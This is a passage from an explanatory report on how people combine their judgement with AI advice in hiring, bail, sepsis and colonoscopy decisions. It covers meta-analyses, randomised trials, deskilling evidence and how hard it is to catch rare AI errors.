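| Predictive, silent on types B and C | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Complementary, silent on types B and C | 80.1% | 28.2% |

With the complementary algorithm, people overrode more advice and made better decisions than both unaided participants and the best possible algorithm working alone. Withholding advice on some applicants also led to better decisions than the predictive algorithm did. This is better evidence for withholding advice than a simulation because real people made the decisions. An ideal decision-maker would have done best with the complementary algorithm that gave no advice on types B and C, making only one mistake in 25. Real participants did no better with it than with the simpler complementary version, perhaps because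 it was harder to understand.

The game made the advice unusually easy to design. The researchers knew exactly what participants knew, everyone could consult a chart of all the applicants, and about a third of those who started had already dropped out after failing questions about the rules. But hospitals don't record everything a doctor notices. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest comparing people's past unaided decisions with the outcomes and aiming the advice at the cases they get wrong. Another option is to vary the recommendations at random and measure the results.

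Such advice is also riskier if people stop overriding it. In the nurse-visit example, a doctor who always followed the ordinary tool would be right about 55 patients. If she always followed the complementary tool, she would be right about only 45, and all 40 frail patients would go without a nurse visit. Participants in the hiring game could see how their algorithm worked. A doctor would similarly need to know that the tool's advice assumes she has already picked out the frail patients.

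## Whether decisions improve

In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring game, people using the complementary algorithm did better than both people alone and the best possible algorithm alone. Few teams of people and AI outperform both, and comparing a team with only one of them can make a weak team look strong.

The doctor in an earlier example was right in 70% of cases alone and 76% with advice from an AI that was right in 80%. The advice improved her decisions, but the hospital would have done better with the AI alone. A more experienced colleague might be right in 85% of cases alone and 83% with the same AI. The colleague would still be more accurate than the AI, but the advice would have made the colleague's decisions worse. Neither pair achieves complementarity, which requires the doctor and AI together to be more accurate than either one alone.

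When the law requires a person to decide, comparing that person's decisions with and without the AI shows whether the AI is worth having. An agency that could let software decide can compare AI-assisted decisions with the AI's own to see what it gains or loses by keeping a person in charge.

### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) did the same for generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. They also add new studies as they appear.

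Both analyses use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a correction for small samples.

| Person with AI compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis, generative AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Better of person alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

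If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. The second row of the 2026 column is based on much less evidence than the first, because only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone.

In the 2024 analysis, teams did worse than the better partner by 0.27 on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. They did better by 0.19 on creation tasks, such as writing, though that gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

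It mattered even more whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the team beat both by 0.46. When the AI did, the team fell short of it by 0.54, although people still did 0.74 better than they had alone. By contrast, the radiologists gained nothing on average from the AI, even though it outperformed most of them.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. But people who do barely better than chance have almost nothing to add to the AI's judgement, as in a similar experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. That explains why the team did not beat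 the AI at spotting fake reviews. The team scored 4 points below the AI because people overrode it anyway.

Comparing teams with the better partner alone is also slightly unfair to the teams. When two averages are noisy, the higher one is more likely to have been raised by luck, so using it as the baseline overstates how well the better partner performs.

The 2026 figures are less certain than their narrow intervals suggest. Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The analysis also combines results for speed, accuracy and creative quality. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. They included only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the AI systems studied are older than those now in use.

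Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more over working alone when the AI explained its recommendations. Teams in the 2026 analysis also did better, on both comparisons, when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The experiments being compared varied in many other ways, and the results were not corrected for the number of comparisons made.

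### What the records can't show

Researchers can usually score every answer in an experiment but seldom can outside one. A child welfare investigation that gets a family help in time can look the same in the records as one that was never needed, and nobody sees what would have happened if the screener had closed the report.

These gaps can make good overrides look bad. Suppose a tool recommends sending 100 patients home today, and 15 of them would return to hospital if they all went. A doctor keeps 20 who look unwell, including 8 of the 15, and the extra day prevents 6 of those 8 readmissions. The hospital's records then show this:

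| | Patients | Returned | Would have returned if sent home today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent home as advised | 80 | 7 (9%) | 7 (9%) |
| Kept against advice | 20 | 2 (10%) | 8 (40%) |

A manager who sees only the first two columns would conclude that 18 of the 20 overrides were unnecessary. The tool would also look safer than it is, because the doctor kept in the hospital many of the patients it misjudged.

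Researchers call the missing outcomes the selective labels problem. Giving the advice in a random subset of cases solves part of it. In the Colorado child welfare trial, researchers could compare harm between the groups for all children, regardless of what the workers had decided. But this comparison does not show which overrides were right or how the tool would have performed alone. Researchers have made the most progress on those questions in pretrial release, where a judge makes a fairly simple choice and the outcome is known within months.

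### A randomised trial of bail recommendations

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer decides whether an arrested person can leave jail on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or must first deposit cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, an experiment randomly assigned whether the officer saw the tool's output at each hearing. Kosuke Imai and others described the experiment in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) and said that, as far as they knew, it was the first randomised field trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges.

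Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of the cases. Their counts give the following rates.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Signature bond, when recommended | 85% | 89% |
| Cash bail, when recommended | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

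Most of the agreement between people's decisions and the recommendations would have occurred without the advice, as was also true of the medical students at Emory. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18.

To find out whether these changes were improvements, Ben-Michael and colleagues considered two kinds of mistake. One is giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, and the other is setting cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. The records show only the first kind, but random assignment makes it possible to compare how often the second occurs with and without the advice. The share of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond is unknown, but it should be the same whether the officer sees the advice or not. Suppose that 600 people in every 1,000 receive a signature bond and behave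 well when the advice is hidden, and 620 do when the officer sees it. Then the officer must have set unnecessary cash bail for 20 fewer people per 1,000 with the advice.

The method gives only a range for the tool alone, because nobody knows how people would have behaved on a signature bond when the tool recommended one but the officer set cash bail. Such disagreements occurred in only 7% to 9% of cases, so the range is narrow enough to be useful.

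The advice did not significantly change the error rate. Automatically following the tool would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail and, for new violent crime, significantly more errors overall.

The tool performed poorly partly because it was strict. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while only about 5% of people were involved in a new violent crime. If both kinds of mistake count equally, any rule that sets cash bail that often will be wrong in about 30% of cases, however well it ranks people by risk. The analysis also leaves out other conditions of release, such as monitoring. If the advice changed those conditions, it could have affected people's behaviour without changing the recorded decision.

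The definition of a mistake has a deeper problem, because it counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have misbehaved on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have stopped them. In their summary of the trial's final results, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If the advice changes one decision in 18 and one person in 20 responds to the difference, it can alter the behaviour of about three people in 1,000.

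The final results are consistent with that calculation. New crimes occurred in 28% of cases with the advice and 27% without it, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly. Griffin and colleagues offer a second explanation, which is that the tool's scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County.

Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviewed research on AI in the courts and concluded that AI tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. The effect may be larger in marginal cases. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences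 a judge faces for a decision. For instance, a judge may fear less blame for a release that the tool recommended. In that case the judge relies on the recommendation for protection from blame as well as for information, so following it more often does not necessarily mean that the judge predicts better.

### Which judges beat the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied strictness directly in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

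An override can mean that a judge ranks defendants differently from the algorithm or only that she is more lenient. To isolate differences in ranking, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead.

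Some of those people were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. They could do this because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, which meant the judges received similar defendants. For example, if judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct by 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see 13%, extending the trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 14% for the whole low-scoring group. Without this step, anywhere from none to 98% of the judges could have been worse than the algorithm, depending on what one assumes about the jailed defendants.

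Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, which shows that judges in a real court can improve on an algorithm's recommendations, though this is uncommon.

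The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar in the data. They had similar years of experience, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used private information. When surveyed, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to jail unrelated low-risk defendants.

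The private information came mostly from a written report, since these judges usually decided before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Judges who spoke to defendants at length might use what they learned better or worse. The comparison also assumes that judges care only about misconduct, as the law in that city requires. The results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants, so other aims are a less likely explanation.

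A court can't let only the best tenth of judges override the algorithm and require the rest to follow it, because the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify that tenth reliably. The overall shares are clearer.

The two pretrial studies tested different things, which helps explain why the tool alone did worse than the officer in Dane County while the algorithm alone did better than most judges in the other city. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's recommendations, including its high rate of cash bail, while Angelova and colleagues tested only how well the algorithm ranked people. The second algorithm was also developed from local data and predicted misconduct well. A tool can therefore rank people better than a judge does and still make worse recommendations if its designers set the wrong cutoff.

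### Advice that people adapt

Counting overrides assumes that people either follow advice or reject it, which can miss effects like those found in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, the sepsis study from October 2026. In its main experiment, 228 American critical care physicians chose treatments for up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each treatment plan combined a decision about fluids with one about vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Five specialists had rated every possible plan without seeing the AI's advice, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that case.

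Each physician received one of three kinds of advice and also treated one case without any.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The AI did better than the original doctors across 6,928 past patients, but its advantage disappeared in the most complicated cases, which is why following it would have worked so badly in these cases. Physicians who saw a single recommendation still did far better than they would have by following it. They also did better than physicians without advice, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), so it is possible but unproven that physicians with AI advice do better than either alone.

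This seems to be partly because physicians edited the advice. A physician might accept the AI's plan for fluids but add a vasopressor. The share who chose a plan one step away from the advice rose from 26% to 39% when the advice was poor and fell from 49% to 21% when it was good. A simple count of overrides would include all these choices, although the advice had probably influenced many of them. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient.

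With only six cases, the benefit of editing may depend on how close the best plan happened to be to the AI's bad recommendation. If the two were often close, small corrections would work unusually well. The physicians also copied the AI's exact plan more often than chance would explain, and they copied poor plans no less often than good ones. The experts' ratings are a reasonable standard, but no patient received these treatments.

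### When the advice comes every day

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, too short to show how people's responses to advice change with daily use. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice took account of repeated use. They define four effects for such trials to measure. Suppose that after a year, a group of doctors would be right in 70% of cases if they had never used an AI, 78% if they were using it for the first time, 74% if they had used it all year, and 66% if they had used it all year and then lost it.

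| Effect | Comparison | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | +8 points |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | −4 points |
| Global | Long use against no use | +4 points |
| Skilling | Losing the AI after long use against no use | −4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the first two effects. Here a short trial would show a gain of 8 points, but a hospital that used the AI for a year would gain 4.

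Many trials randomize, case by case, whether to show the AI's advice. The same doctor then works both with and without it, so what she learns from one patient can affect how she treats the next. If alerts gradually wear her out, showing them for half her patients will tire her less than full adoption would, and the trial will overstate their usefulness. The Dane County trial used this design. Imai and colleagues tested for carry-over between cases and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi point out that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

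The paper proposes a design in which some decision-makers have the AI throughout, some never have it, and the rest gain or lose access at staggered times. This makes all four effects measurable but requires more decision-makers, which a small hospital may not have. The paper tests the design with mathematics and simulations, so it doesn't establish how large habituation is in practice.

### Losing skill, or not

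Evidence on how AI affects doctors' own skills comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced specialists at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI. In procedures done without AI, the specialists found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

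The before-and-after design leaves other explanations open. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published objections, including that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long specialists spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of procedures before the AI period, 39.5% during it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences among patients, their detection rate afterwards was no better or worse than before. The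 rates for experienced doctors were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The trial also had no comparison group, and some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few procedures in the last phase.

Experiments with chatbots give clearer evidence of short-term harm, though for a different kind of task. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments with fractions or reading questions. Some could ask a chatbot for help until the researchers removed it without warning. Everyone then did the same last three problems alone.

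| Final problems, without AI | Solved after AI help | Solved without earlier help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without earlier help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and the chatbot helped weak participants avoid exclusion. The second experiment instead tested participants before they could use the chatbot. The gap in solved problems shrank to 6 points but remained significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

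People who said they had mostly asked for answers did worst, solving 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without help. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start.

The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody tested the participants again later. Payment did not depend on correct answers, so some people may have lost patience when the AI help ended. The group without AI had also just practised on a dozen problems. Liu and colleagues have good evidence that help can replace practice and effort within a session, but not that professionals lose established skills over years.

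Doctors need some ability to judge a case alone to notice when the AI's advice is wrong, so any loss of that ability would matter even in a hospital where the AI is always available.

### When the AI is usually right

AI systems now outperform doctors by a wide margin on some tasks. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported a study in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the AI was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The study did not test how well doctors decide with the AI's help.

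The earlier formula for joint accuracy sets a demanding standard for overrides when the answer is yes or no. The standard is even harder to meet for diagnoses, because a doctor who rejects a wrong one must still find the right one. Suppose a doctor reviews 100 diagnoses from an AI that is right in 80% of cases. She recognises half of its 20 errors and replaces them with the right diagnosis 47% of the time, which corrects about five. To improve on the AI, she must reject fewer than five of its 80 right diagnoses, or about 6%. If the AI's accuracy rises to 95%, the same skill corrects only about one case in 100, and she must reject no more than about 1% of its right diagnoses. These figures may overstate her skill, because the cases the AI gets wrong are probably hard for doctors too.

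The 2024 meta-analysis supports the same conclusion. Teams gained on tasks where people were stronger than the AI and lost on tasks where the AI was stronger. As AI systems improve, more tasks move into the second group. A doctor may then make much better decisions with the AI than she did before, even as her overrides reduce accuracy by a growing amount.

Rare errors are also harder to find. If a doctor sees 20 recommendations a day and checking each takes two minutes, the work looks like this, even if she catches every error:

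| AI accuracy | Wrong recommendations | Checking time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Four a day | 10 minutes |
| 99% | One a week | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 99.9% | One every ten weeks | 33 hours |

Few doctors will keep checking carefully for ten weeks to find one mistake, and doctors will have had little practice at recognising one when it comes. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people check when it is worth the effort, which implies the same thing. A doctor who stops checking may be using her time sensibly, unless the rare error is catastrophic. The experiments with mazes, meals and glaucoma referrals can't show how vigilant people would be when errors are this rare, because their AI was wrong in a fifth or a quarter of cases.

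Checking would take less time if a hospital knew where the errors were likely to be. Suppose an AI is right in 99% of cases, and half of its errors fall among the 5% of cases where its confidence is lowest. A doctor who checked only those cases would spend 20 minutes per error found, compared with 3 hours 20 minutes if they checked every case. The other half of the errors would reach patients unless someone happened to have information the AI lacked.
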